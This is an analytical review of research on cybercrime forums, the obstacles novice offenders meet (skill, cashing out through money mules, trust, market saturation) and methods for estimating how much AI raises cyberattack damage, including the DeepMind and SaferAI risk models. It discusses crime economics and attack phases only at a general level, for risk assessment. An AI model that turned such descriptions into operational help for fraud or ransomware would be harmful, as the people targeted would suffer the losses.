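*Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) uses a leaked database of public posts and private messages from the forum nulled.io. The database covers January 2015 to May 2016 and contains about 3.5 million posts by 299,682 users. Nearly 600,000 accounts registered in that period, so about half never posted in public.

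The team used an AI model to label the opening post of each thread as benign, grey or crime-related. Grey posts might help someone commit a crime but had no clearly illegal purpose. On 100 posts that four researchers had labelled by hand, the model was right 83% of the time. Across the forum, it labelled 25.6% of opening posts as crime-related, 40.7% as grey and 30.0% as benign, with the rest unclear.

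The study reports that more than a third of users disclosed criminal activity at least once, but that figure is 37.5% of the roughly 33,000 people who started a thread, or about 4% of everyone who posted. The true share was probably higher, because the team didn't label replies or private messages. But "crime-related" covered requests as well as offers. One of the study's examples is a person who has the source code of a remote access trojan and doesn't know how to turn it into a working program. That person sounds stuck, but gets the same label as a successful seller of stolen accounts.

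Users tended to stay at the same level from one thread to the next, and when they changed, they usually moved one step, such as from benign to grey. This fits a gradual drift into crime, but it would also fit users who had been offending all along and slowly became comfortable talking about it.

Of the people who started threads, 46% also sent at least one private message. Among the types of post, the number of grey threads a person had started most strongly predicted whether they did. A seller can post a vague advertisement in public and settle the details in private. In an ordinary copy of the forum, without the private messages, that seller might look like a hobbyist who never progressed.

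People can also move to another site. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) studied exploit.in, a forum that charges for access to certain sections, and the researchers had to pay the fee. Dark Reading's *Inside the Informal Economy of Workers Supporting Cybercrime* reports on a study that followed members of a public forum from 2012 to 2020. About 7% drifted towards criminal forums, and roughly a quarter of those moved there for good. On the public forum, they would have seemed to lose interest.

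Freelancers who do ordinary technical work without asking what it is for are the hardest to classify, because they don't fit neatly into any of the four outcomes. In *Extending drift theory to cybercrime forum participation*, Paquet-Clouston and Vincendon (2025) studied 105 digital workers on cybercrime forums. They argue that such people are neither fully law-abiding nor openly criminal, and that outsiders can confirm their involvement only if the workers themselves disclose a crime. A web developer of this kind may have no interest in hacking but enough skill to be useful to people who do.

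### An example with 1,000 newcomers

An invented example helps show why the size of the stuck group matters. Suppose 1,000 newcomers join a forum. Of these, 900 lose interest, 80 settle for easy tools, 15 are stuck for lack of skill and 5 progress to more serious crime. For simplicity, the example assumes that nobody moves out of sight.

Now suppose an AI model removes the skill obstacle completely. Nothing changes for the 900 or the 80, and the 5 were already progressing. The 15 who were stuck now progress too, which brings the total to 20. The AI has affected only 1.5% of the newcomers, but four times as many people now commit serious crimes.

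A fourfold increase is the most these numbers allow, because it assumes that only a lack of skill held people back. If 10 of the 15 could write the malware but then failed to cash out, the number of people who progress would only double, to 10.

The starting numbers matter even more. The table adds a second invented forum, where 100 of the people who seemed to have lost interest were actually stuck.

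| | Forum A | Forum B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lose interest | 900 | 800 |
| Settle for easy tools | 80 | 80 |
| Stuck for lack of skill | 15 | 115 |
| Progress | 5 | 5 |
| Progress once the skill obstacle is gone | 20 | 120 |

If people who are stuck also stop posting, 915 people disappear from each forum. A researcher who counted posts, active days or boards visited could get identical results from both. Yet removing the skill obstacle would multiply the number who progress by 4 on Forum A and by 24 on Forum B. Counting more posts of the same kind would not help the researcher tell the forums apart, because they differ in what people wanted, which post counts do not measure.

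People can also move between these categories. Some of the 900 might have stayed interested if their first attempt had worked, and some of the 80 might choose a more ambitious crime if it became as easy as renting a booter. Better tools would then affect more than the 15 people who were stuck at the start. But people who find everything easy may also get bored sooner, as the booter operators did.

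Researchers could learn more by interviewing people who left, or by checking whether an account's last post was an unanswered technical question. An unanswered question would still leave some doubt, because the person who asked it may have found the answer elsewhere.

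## What ready-made tools supply and what they leave to the offender

A novice can commit the simplest cybercrimes without learning how attack software works. People who rent a booter pay, name a target and wait, and Collier and colleagues write that customers of such services need "no technical skill whatsoever". It is less clear how far a person can get by buying tools and services, and what a buyer still has to do alone.

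### Making a tool, operating it and running a business

Making an attack tool takes the most technical skill. Operating one takes less, especially if the tool is a finished product. Running a business that uses it takes other abilities, such as handling suppliers, complaints and money.

Zeus, a program for stealing banking details, shows how work can shift from a tool's buyer to a paid service. According to Collier and colleagues, it appeared in 2007 and sold for several thousand dollars a copy. The buyer then had to find or write configuration files for particular banks and get the program onto victims' computers. Operating Zeus took at least moderate skill. After the source code leaked, nobody had much reason to pay for a copy, so people in the Zeus community began to set up and maintain the program for clients for a monthly fee. Customers kept paying even though the software was now free,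 which suggests that they needed someone to set it up and maintain it.

Renting has since become cheap. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) gives 2022 prices of $75 a week, or $125 to $200 a month, for programs that steal data from a victim's computer. The low price of ready-made products may help explain why low-skilled forum members had little use for AI coding tools, as Hughes and colleagues found.

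But a tool covers only part of a crime. Bhalerao, Aliapoulios and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains*, list what a spammer who buys no services has to do: send the e-mails, acquire mailing lists, build online shops, arrange web hosting, register domain names, get the products to customers, accept payments and provide customer service. Several of these are ordinary tasks in running a small online shop. The spammer can outsource some of the work, but then has to find specialists, pay them and notice when they do the job badly.

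### What the dark web markets sold

*Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed measurement of what offenders can buy. The team identified the components that eight common criminal business models need, such as malware, hosting or a way to cash out, and looked for them on eight anonymous dark web markets that operated between 2011 and 2017, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. These markets mostly sold drugs, but the team found about 44,000 other listings with more than 564,000 transactions.

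They chose these markets because anonymous buyers and sellers who trade only once can realistically deal only in standard goods. If a criminal component had become a standard good, like a phone charger, it should have been on sale there.

The markets published customer reviews but not sales figures, so the researchers counted each review as one sale. Their revenue totals are therefore minimums. A program trained on hand-labelled examples sorted the listings into categories. Its precision and recall averaged a little over 75%, so the figures for the smaller categories are approximate.

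| Component | Listings | Revenue, 2011–2017 | Median price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7,864,318 | $14.85 |
| Websites, proxies and hacked servers | 664 | $286,405 | $8.72 |
| E-mail lists and spam services | 550 | $97,280 | $7.34 |
| Phone numbers and accounts | 261 | $74,587 | $9.90 |
| Malware | 310 | $57,598 | $5.45 |
| Botnets | 125 | $46,904 | $14.73 |
| Exploits (code that uses a software weakness) | 115 | $17,603 | $5.26 |
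| Remote access trojans | 105 | $16,070 | $5.41 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $12,815 | $5.70 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,182 | $16.40 |

Cash-out brought in about 93% of the revenue. The other nine categories together brought in about $610,000 over the whole period. Buyers spent $2.6 million on guides, more than four times what they spent on those nine categories. The guides were mainly about bitcoin, making money and scamming.

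Most of what was sold in the cash-out category (the top row) still left the offender to get the money out. The three best-selling groups of listings, which accounted for 69% of the category's sales, were computer-generated card numbers, full details of stolen cards, and guides to making money or recruiting money mules (people who pass on stolen funds). Someone who buys a stolen card number, for example, still has to turn it into money before the bank blocks the card. A few sellers did exchange bitcoin for cash, but the size of the category mainly shows that many people were buying things they hoped to profit from.

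The team found no listings for customer service, malicious JavaScript, or web injects, which alter what a victim sees on a bank's website. A keyword search of the whole data set found none either. Other components were available only in limited forms. Ransomware dominated the malware category, although offenders use many other kinds of malware. The phone listings offered numbers and hacked accounts, but not the persuasive callers that phone scammers need.

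Paquet-Clouston, García and colleagues (2022) report in *Entanglement* that Akyazi and colleagues also found only a limited number of advertised criminal services on Hack Forums, a very different kind of site.

### Why there were so few listings

Van Wegberg's team found their sales figures puzzling. The FBI had estimated that ransomware took in more than $1 billion in 2016, and the parts for a ransomware operation seemed to be on sale. If anyone could buy and assemble those parts, many newcomers should have entered and sales of parts should have grown quickly. Excluding cash-out, monthly sales tripled between 2013 and 2017, but only from about $5,000 to about $15,000. The researchers concluded that critical parts of these crimes remain hard to outsource and that would-be criminal entrepreneurs still face barriers to entry.

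Offenders may also have been buying elsewhere. Van Wegberg and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous markets don't suit subscriptions, offers in languages other than English, or affiliate programmes, in which partners carry out attacks for a share of the proceeds. An affiliate who joined a ransomware group would not have appeared in the study's data.

Much of the work can also be done openly. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues studied three people who ran websites offering altered Android apps that contained banking malware, part of a scheme that infected nearly 800,000 phones in Russia. One of them ordered the text for the websites on a legal internet marketing forum with more than 400,000 registered members. By matching usernames, the researchers estimated that at least 7.2% of that forum's users also posted on cybercrime forums. They also cite a study of five Dutch criminal investigations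 in which offenders sought out IT specialists. In three of the five, the collaboration was based on a legal business relationship.

Trade on closed forums is also evidence against the low estimates. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2026) report in *Crime VIP* that until 2013 the busiest board on the Russian-English forum they studied was a general one for other topics. Buying and selling then overtook it and has remained high since.

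A small number of listings on anonymous markets is therefore weak evidence that a component can't be bought. But the people behind the Android websites had found what they needed, including a supplier who paid them for each infected phone and somewhere to order their texts, and they still struggled to earn an income. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues describe them as amateurs who tried every legal and illegal way to make money from their websites. A count of listings cannot measure this difficulty in earning an income.

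### How a cybercrime business grows

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as people trying to run a technology start-up. Its model has six stages, and Collier and colleagues' description of booters includes an example of each.

| Stage | Meaning | Example from booters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preconditions | Something makes the crime possible | Gamers want to disconnect opponents, and the internet has many badly configured machines to exploit |
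| Barriers to entry | A newcomer must have certain skills or resources | An operator needs a website and attack capacity |
| Pathways to scale | There are ways to grow beyond early experiments | Operators rent attacks to people who could not launch their own |
| Bottlenecks | Something slows that growth | Few competent people are willing to manage the servers |
| Weak defenders | Nobody stops the crime, or those who try have little success | Operators replace banned servers |
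| Saturation | Growth reaches a limit | Operators compete for the same customers |

The team writes on Light Blue Touchpaper that criminals also lack outside finance. A malware gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits.

The model rests on case studies, and almost any successful crime could be made to fit its six broad stages afterwards, so it works better as a checklist than as a forecast. It does show that the obstacles people meet depend on what they are trying to do. Barriers to entry can stop a first offence, while bottlenecks, defenders and saturation mostly affect someone who wants to make a living from crime or cause harm on a large scale. For example, a crowded market for booters doesn't affect a teenager who rents one for an evening.

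### Getting the money out

Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley made the best-known argument that cash-out is the real limit in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011). They point out that the US rule Regulation E guarantees that consumers get their money back if someone steals their bank password. A transfer made with a stolen password can always be disputed and reversed. To keep the money, the thief needs a transfer that nobody can reverse, which generally has to come from somebody who cannot deny making it.

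Thieves therefore use money mules, who often don't know they are helping a criminal. Suppose a thief uses Ann's password to move $2,000 from her account to Bob's. Bob, who believes he has a job processing payments, sends the $2,000 on by a method that can't be reversed. When Ann complains, the bank reverses the first transfer and takes $2,000 back from Bob, so he bears the loss.

In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley conclude that the bottleneck in online fraud appears to be recruiting mules rather than stealing passwords. A thief with 1,000 working passwords and two mules can steal only as much as the two mules can pass on, so another 1,000 passwords would add nothing. In *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing Is Wrong*, Herley calls password theft "a terrible business opportunity".

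The argument is persuasive for US consumer bank accounts but weaker for other countries and other kinds of account, which have different rules. Cryptocurrency has also given criminals another way to collect money since Florêncio and Herley made the argument. A ransomware victim who pays in cryptocurrency makes the transfer personally, and no bank can reverse it. The gang still has to turn the payment into money it can spend without being traced, but it doesn't need a Bob for every victim.

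Offenders who aren't after money, such as a gamer with a grudge or a man trying to read his girlfriend's messages, don't need to cash out, and someone who only wants to destroy data can do a great deal of damage without doing so. Difficulty cashing out can spoil a first attempt at bank fraud, and it matters most to someone who wants a regular income, because they have to get money out every month without being caught. The unusually long discussions on Dread's laundering board are consistent with this.

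### Finding someone to trust

Buying a component means sending money to an anonymous criminal. Dark web markets try to make this safer with customer reviews and escrow, in which the market holds the payment until the buyer receives the goods. Even so, van Wegberg and colleagues found that a jump in botnet revenue in the summer of 2014 came from a single listing titled "source", which had ten reviews, most of them negative. They also noticed that listings for stolen cards lasted longer than expected, given that a card is usually worthless after its first use. One possible explanation they offer is that some sellers kept selling cards that didn't work.

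Collier and colleagues quote a booter user who rented server capacity and went without service for more than a week. The provider then supplied half the order, promised the rest or a refund by midnight, and blocked the user the next day. Unlike a legal business, the user had no contract to enforce and could only post a warning in a chat channel.

Vetting newcomers does not eliminate cheating. The forum that Mischinger and colleagues studied admits people only by invitation or for a fee, so members have something to lose if they are banned. It also has a board for arbitrating disputes, which was not among its five busiest boards in 2020 but was in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The researchers think this reflects the forum's efforts to avoid becoming a "lemon market", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad and honest sellers give up. But an increase in cheating would produce the same figures.

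A novice who buys a $5 program from a dishonest seller loses little and can try another seller. The stakes are higher for someone who depends on the same partners every month, especially if one of them handles the money and could keep it. They are highest in large crimes, where a partner may know enough to send everyone else to prison. An outsider can learn to use a tool in an afternoon, but earning enough trust from experienced criminals to be given a share of a ransom takes much longer.

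### Keeping the service running

The largest booters use dozens of servers. Someone has to rent, configure and secure them, and move the service when a hosting company shuts it down. Someone also has to answer customers whose payments have failed or who can't work out how to launch an attack. Collier and colleagues report a distinct shortage of competent people willing to manage the servers. When one of these people quits, the booter can quickly lose its reputation and its customers.

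One former operator said building the service was easy, but "providing the power to run it is the tricky part". He had to search for usable machines and filter the results again every few hours. Moderators of criminal forums have similar complaints. They read hundreds of posts by hand, often for around $20 a month or for nothing.

Collier and colleagues say that most groups had not automated this repetitive work because they lacked the technical skill. A booter operator can sell thousands of attacks without being able to program, but a good programmer in the same position would spend less time on routine tasks and could perhaps handle more customers.

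A novice who rents a booter never sees the work of running it. The operator has to do that work for as long as the income lasts, and the boredom that drives operators out builds up over months. Boredom is probably less of an obstacle for the most harmful groups, since a gang collecting large ransoms can pay someone else to do the tedious work. The interviews were with people who ran booters, which are cheap services with small profits, so they are not a good guide to how a ransomware gang deals with staff turnover.

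### Police, payment companies and hosting companies

Customers of these services usually assume that their offences are too petty to interest the police, and Collier and colleagues think this is generally true. The people who run the services often believe that legal responsibility falls on the customers, which is generally wrong. Operators therefore face a greater risk of arrest than the novices who use their services, though they may not realise it.

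Much of the trouble offenders face comes from payment and hosting companies rather than the police. Security software is another obstacle, but buying a service can help with that. The developers of data-stealing programs keep updating them to avoid detection, so customers benefit without understanding how the evasion works.

The criminal trade as a whole has recovered well from police action. Sales of cybercrime components fell after Silk Road closed in 2013, then grew rapidly on four newer markets. They fell again when police acted against Silk Road 2, when the owners of a market called Evolution ran off with their customers' money, and when another market suddenly disappeared. AlphaBay then grew larger than any of them before the FBI and Dutch police closed it in July 2017. But total sales are weak evidence of how individual sellers fared. Someone who had spent months collecting good reviews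 on Silk Road 2 lost them when it closed, and the sellers who did well on AlphaBay may have been different people.

Large attacks attract more attention from the authorities than small ones. In 2021, ransomware groups attacked Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company, and Kaseya, a software company, and Lusthaus (2025) notes that these attacks drew in the highest levels of government. An offender who earns small amounts can go unnoticed for years, but one who shuts down a fuel pipeline will almost always become a priority for the police.

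### Too many sellers

A crime that requires no skill is hard to earn much from because anyone can do it. A person can rent attack capacity and resell it through a website. One booter operator told Collier and colleagues that 70% of his capacity came from other sites. When a smaller service goes down, its customers quickly move to a competitor, so a few reliable providers grow while many others come and go.

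The dark web markets were similarly lopsided. Just under 10% of vendors (174) took 80% of the revenue from cybercrime components. They averaged about $40,000 each, and the most successful took more than $1.1 million. The remaining vendors averaged less than $1,000 each over the years the study covered. True incomes were higher, because the revenue figures are minimums and some vendors sold under several names or on sites outside the study, but they would have to have been much higher for most vendors to live on them.

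A few people make a lot of money. Van Wegberg and colleagues mention a young booter operator who, according to British police, made $385,000. Stories like this probably attract more newcomers than the market can support.

Suppose ten operators share $10,000 of booter sales a month, or $1,000 each. If booters become easier to set up and the number of operators doubles, but customers spend the same total, each operator earns $500. If the new operators cut their prices, customers may buy more attacks with the same money. A saturated market therefore limits who can earn a living from booters, but it has no effect on whether someone commits a first offence, and the number of victims can still rise.

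### Reaching well-defended targets

Renting a booter will not get anyone into a bank's internal network. Even if novices can commit minor crimes with tools they pay for, technical skill may still determine who can break into a well-secured target.

The market data support this view. The exploits on the markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied had a median price of $5.26 and were mostly ordinary code for well-known software. Rare exploits, such as those for iPhones or the Chrome browser, are traded in specialised markets or private deals that a novice is unlikely to hear about. The researchers also think that groups carrying out complex crimes probably still do much of the work themselves. Collier and colleagues likewise describe a large volume of low-value crime, along with rare but very harmful attacks by small specialist teams.

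The person who profits from a sophisticated attack does not need the skill to carry it out. Lusthaus describes a criminal industry of coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and their protectors, many of whom belong to groups that resemble firms. He gives DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind the Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya attacks, as examples of highly professional organisations. With money and an introduction, a manager in such a firm can rely on a colleague's technical skill, and an affiliate can buy access to a network that someone else has already broken into.

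An attacker doesn't always have to breach a well-defended target to cause severe harm either. A small hospital with old computers may be easier to attack than a bank, and its patients could suffer more than the bank's customers would.

Still, when a target has good defences, somebody has to get through them. If only a few hundred people in the world can do that, their number limits how many such attacks take place, however many managers and affiliates want to work with them. A lack of technical skill is therefore a poor explanation for why novices don't commit a first offence, but a much better one for why the most sophisticated attacks are rare.

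## How uplift is calculated and why the bottleneck matters

A claim that AI will double the damage from cybercrime can mean several things. Twice as many people might attack, or the same people might attack twice as often. Their attempts might succeed twice as often, or each success might do twice the damage. A lack of skill limits some of these factors much more than others, so anyone estimating uplift has to treat them separately.

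### Kinds of uplift

Absolute uplift is the difference between the results with and without AI, and relative uplift is their ratio. Suppose AI raises a novice's success rate from 1% to 3% and an experienced offender's from 60% to 80%. The novice has the larger relative uplift (3 times, against 1.33 times). But if each makes 1,000 attempts, the novice gains 20 successes and the experienced offender gains 200.

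Relative uplift also can't be calculated when the baseline is zero. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of script kiddies attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does that today, no multiplier can describe the change, and someone has to guess an absolute number. This is a problem because people worry a lot about novices doing things they previously couldn't do at all.

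Murray and colleagues distinguish efficacy uplift (a higher success rate), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims). Their volume uplift combines the number of attackers with the attempts each one makes, so it could be high because newcomers are joining or because existing offenders are working faster. The table below uses invented numbers to show attackers and attempts per attacker separately.

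| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Success rate | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Damage per success | $10,000 | $15,000 | 1.5 |
| Total damage per year | $100,000 | $720,000 | 7.2 |

Someone who measured only the success rate here would report a doubling and miss most of the increase.

### Hard steps and easy steps

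Most crimes take several steps. If all of them must work, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a crime has two steps, an easy one that works 90% of the time and a hard one that works 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 90 would succeed.

If AI raises the success rate of the easy step from 0.90 to 0.99, total successes rise from 90 to 99, or 1.1 times as many. An evaluator who tested only that step would be impressed, because its failures fall by nine tenths. If AI instead raises the success rate of the hard step from 0.10 to 0.30, total successes rise from 90 to 270, or three times as many, even though the hard step still fails most of the time.

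Working time follows a similar rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose AI can help with only three hours (30%) of a ten-hour job. If it halves those three hours, the job takes 8.5 hours and is 1.18 times as fast. If it removes them entirely, the job takes seven hours and is 10 ÷ 7 = 1.43 times as fast. A better AI model can't beat that limit unless it also helps with the other seven hours.

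Both calculations show why the bottleneck matters so much. They also assume that everything else stays the same, including the number of attempts, but that assumption is wrong for some crimes.

### When faster easy steps cause more harm

An easy step can still take up most of a criminal's working time. Suppose a scammer works 40 hours a week. Each approach to a possible victim takes him half an hour, and one approach in 100 succeeds. Each success then takes another five hours, mostly spent getting the money. He therefore works 55 hours per success, 50 of them on approaches, and averages 0.73 victims a week.

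AI then cuts the time for each approach to three minutes. His success rate is still 1% and he has learned nothing, but each success now takes him ten hours, so he averages four victims a week, 5.5 times as many as before. All of the increase comes from speeding up a step he could already do.

The approaches needed little skill, but they took 91% of his time, so they were the bottleneck in hours. Once AI has shortened them, getting the money takes half his time. Even if the approaches took no time, he could reach only eight victims a week.

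So speeding up the easy steps can do a lot of harm when profit depends on volume, as in mass scams. It helps much less if a password thief is short of money mules, or if someone lacks the skill to break into the particular bank they want to target.

### Google DeepMind's search for the costly stages

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) look for bottlenecks across whole attacks. They distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster or more numerous. They argue that the main risk is that stages that used to be expensive, slow or dependent on rare expertise become far easier. For example, finding a previously unknown software weakness can take an expert months.

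Their framework has four stages. They first assembled a "basket" of seven common kinds of attack, based partly on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The idea is borrowed from economists, who measure inflation with a basket of goods. Second, they looked for the costly parts of each kind of attack. Third, they chose tests for AI models that resemble those parts. Finally, they ran the tests to judge how far an AI model could cut an attacker's costs.

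To find the costly parts of an attack, ten Google security experts estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 very damaging attacks, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak and Stuxnet, which the team lists among attacks on critical infrastructure. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. The team converted working days into money at $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

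| Phase of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the attack tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Carrying out the final aim | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8.3% |
| Controlling the hijacked machines | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installing malware | 2 | 3.2% |

Amdahl's law applies to costs too. In an attack with these average shares, an AI model that made the first phase free would let the same budget pay for at most 1.56 times as many attacks. Making malware installation free would increase the number by only about 3%.

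These shares are a poor guide to what stops novices. A phase that a novice finds impossible may take a Google specialist only a morning, so it would look unimportant as a share of the specialist's costs. The 13 attacks were also exceptional, and the list of phases doesn't separately include laundering money or finding trustworthy partners. The team tried the framework on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges, but AI has advanced so far since then that only the method is still of interest.

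### How the SaferAI risk models work

Murray and colleagues go further and estimate damage in dollars per year. Their project, led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI and published in December 2025, produced risk models for nine scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the general method.

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The attackers range from an amateur with several days and up to $1,000 to spend, to the top hacking unit of a leading state. The researchers estimate four inputs for each scenario: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

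Their most fully documented scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, where each "attacker" is a gang of about ten people. They began with a baseline in which AI gives no real help. To estimate an attack's chance of success, they used MITRE's catalogue of attack methods to divide it into steps, then estimated the chance of completing each step if the previous one succeeded. They treated two preparatory steps as certain to succeed.

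| Step | Baseline chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher access rights | 70% |
| Exploring the network | 85% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Keeping control from outside | 90% |
| Taking the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting files and blocking recovery | 80% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% |

The baseline is then 10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% × about $0.8 million, or roughly $102 million a year.

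No step in this table is as hard as the 10% step in the invented example. If AI made the hardest step (running malicious code) work every time, successful attacks would only double. If it did the same for all nine steps, they would increase almost sixteenfold. In this scenario, AI therefore has to help with several steps to raise the success rate by much.

About 80% of the $0.8 million is the victim's cost of recovering from the attack. The rest is the average ransom payment across all victims, including the 70% who pay nothing. A gang that never got paid would therefore still cause most of the damage for as long as it kept attacking, so difficulty collecting money limits harm mainly by making attackers give up.

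To estimate what AI changes, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software weaknesses from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine that gangs had an AI model that could solve every task up to a certain point in the ranking. The experts estimated how many gangs would attack and how often they would get into a network. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

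Nine human experts did this for the ransomware scenario, discussed their answers in an online workshop and then revised them, which took weeks or months. For the results across all nine scenarios, the researchers instead had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each round, it picks one expert, draws a value for each input from that expert's range and multiplies the values. The 100,000 rounds produce a spread of possible yearly losses instead of a single number.

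### What the risk models found

The researchers compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first, which they called the state of the art, used the best benchmark scores they had in October 2025, so it is now out of date. The second was a hypothetical AI model that could solve all the benchmark tasks.

With the AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most, relative to the baseline, in the amateur scenario, where one person uses phishing e-mails to redirect invoice payments. The simulated experts thought AI would help this person write convincing messages and research the recipients. The number of attacks also grew most in this scenario and in one where small groups steal data with purchased passwords.

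That only partly fits the idea that AI helps most where volume matters. Extra attempts per attacker were not the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts thought that attackers who made many more attempts would run a greater risk of detection and need more infrastructure. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, and none of the four inputs explained most of the increase in every scenario.

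There was little sign that ransomware gangs would move on to bigger targets. The number of gangs attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. Results for attacks on power companies were mixed.

Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools could hinder these attackers. But part of the fall may come from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline did. This removed some of the extreme values that had raised the baseline average.

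Seven out of nine is weaker evidence of broad agreement than it sounds, because the researchers had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. They also assumed that attackers could use AI without guardrails and that defenders would not improve their defences in response.

The estimates are very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario with the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers put yearly damage between $9 million and $1.7 billion (the 5th and 95th percentiles), so the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the wide range supports that advice.

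### Whether AI can change the number of attackers

The number of attackers can change in these risk models. In the ransomware scenario, it starts at 10 gangs. The simulated experts put the most likely number at about 12 with the AI of October 2025 and about 18 with AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks.

The baseline is itself very uncertain. The researchers guessed that about 700 affiliates existed worldwide, based on what they knew of LockBit, a large ransomware operation, and its rivals. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of about the right size, that 80 of those attacked smaller companies, that 32 of those both stole and encrypted data, and that about 10 of those got in through a software weakness. Their plausible range for this baseline of 10 was 1 to 40, so an increase from 10 to 18 is well within the uncertainty.

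The human experts disagreed about whether better AI would lead to new gangs. Some thought the hardest barrier was being accepted as an affiliate, and pointed out that LockBit had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new gangs to start without a sponsor, using old ransomware code that was already public.

The simulation also does not connect the number of attackers to the success rate, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. This omission could matter a great deal, because more people would probably try a crime that worked more often. The risk models could therefore underestimate AI's effect on novices, though a crowded market would put some of them off.

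### What forum research can add

Forum research can help with some of these inputs much more than others.

| Input | What forum research can show | What it usually can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline help | Which tools, guides and services people can get, and at what price | Private sales and help from friends |
| Number of attackers | How many accounts ask questions, sell things and stay active | How many people offend, and how many are stuck |
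| Attempts per attacker | Some sales and customer reviews | Most attempts, especially failed ones |
| Success at each step | Which steps people ask or complain about | How often people succeed |
| Damage | Some of what sellers earn | What victims lose |

Forum research is most useful for setting the baseline. An estimate that treats writing an attack tool as a necessary step for every novice is wrong if novices can rent one for the price of a meal. Forum research can also suggest which steps might be hard, such as laundering money, but it can't show whether the success rate at such a step is 10% or 60%.

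Archives of website defacements are a partial exception. The hackers in the Dutch study reported an average of about 41 defacements each, but they had no reason to report their failures, so even these archives can't be used to calculate a success rate. Murray and colleagues had the same problem with ransomware, since attackers publish little, and most of it is about attacks that worked.

Forum research reveals little about ransomware gangs, the subject of the best-documented scenario. It is more relevant to the amateur phishing scenario, which is the closest of the nine to the novices that forum studies describe. But the estimates of AI uplift for that scenario come entirely from simulated experts.

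### The case for and against expert estimates

The best argument for asking experts is that nobody has data linking benchmark scores to the amount of crime. Trials that compare people with and without AI are more direct, but they are expensive and can only test AI that already exists. It is also impossible to run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers. The nuclear industry has long used expert estimates for similar reasons.

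Writing the estimates as numbers also makes disagreements easier to find. Two people who both say AI will "significantly" increase ransomware may have very different increases in mind. If one says 12 gangs and the other says 60, they can discuss why their estimates differ.

Some evidence suggests that experts pay attention to the numbers they see. In one test, the SaferAI team falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting an implausible number about today's crime is easier than predicting how a future AI model will change it.

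The experts' answers warrant caution. Only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, and they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave a value for a world with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

The simulated experts also produced some odd results, sometimes predicting less uplift from a more capable AI model. They agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but five versions of the same AI model may share the same mistakes.

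Benchmarks add more uncertainty. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that benchmarks use proxy tasks, which only estimate the abilities an attacker might use. Whether attackers adopt AI also depends on factors outside the model, and adoption was still low when the paper was written. A model's score can therefore improve greatly without any change in crime.

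Swanda later co-wrote the SaferAI risk models, which try to include more of these outside factors but still depend on benchmarks. For ransom negotiations, the team used Cybench scores because the benchmark's encryption tasks might give some indication of how well a gang can lock files. But the scores are very weak evidence of whether AI can persuade a frightened company to pay. The team acknowledges that neither benchmark suits this step, and neither tests phishing.

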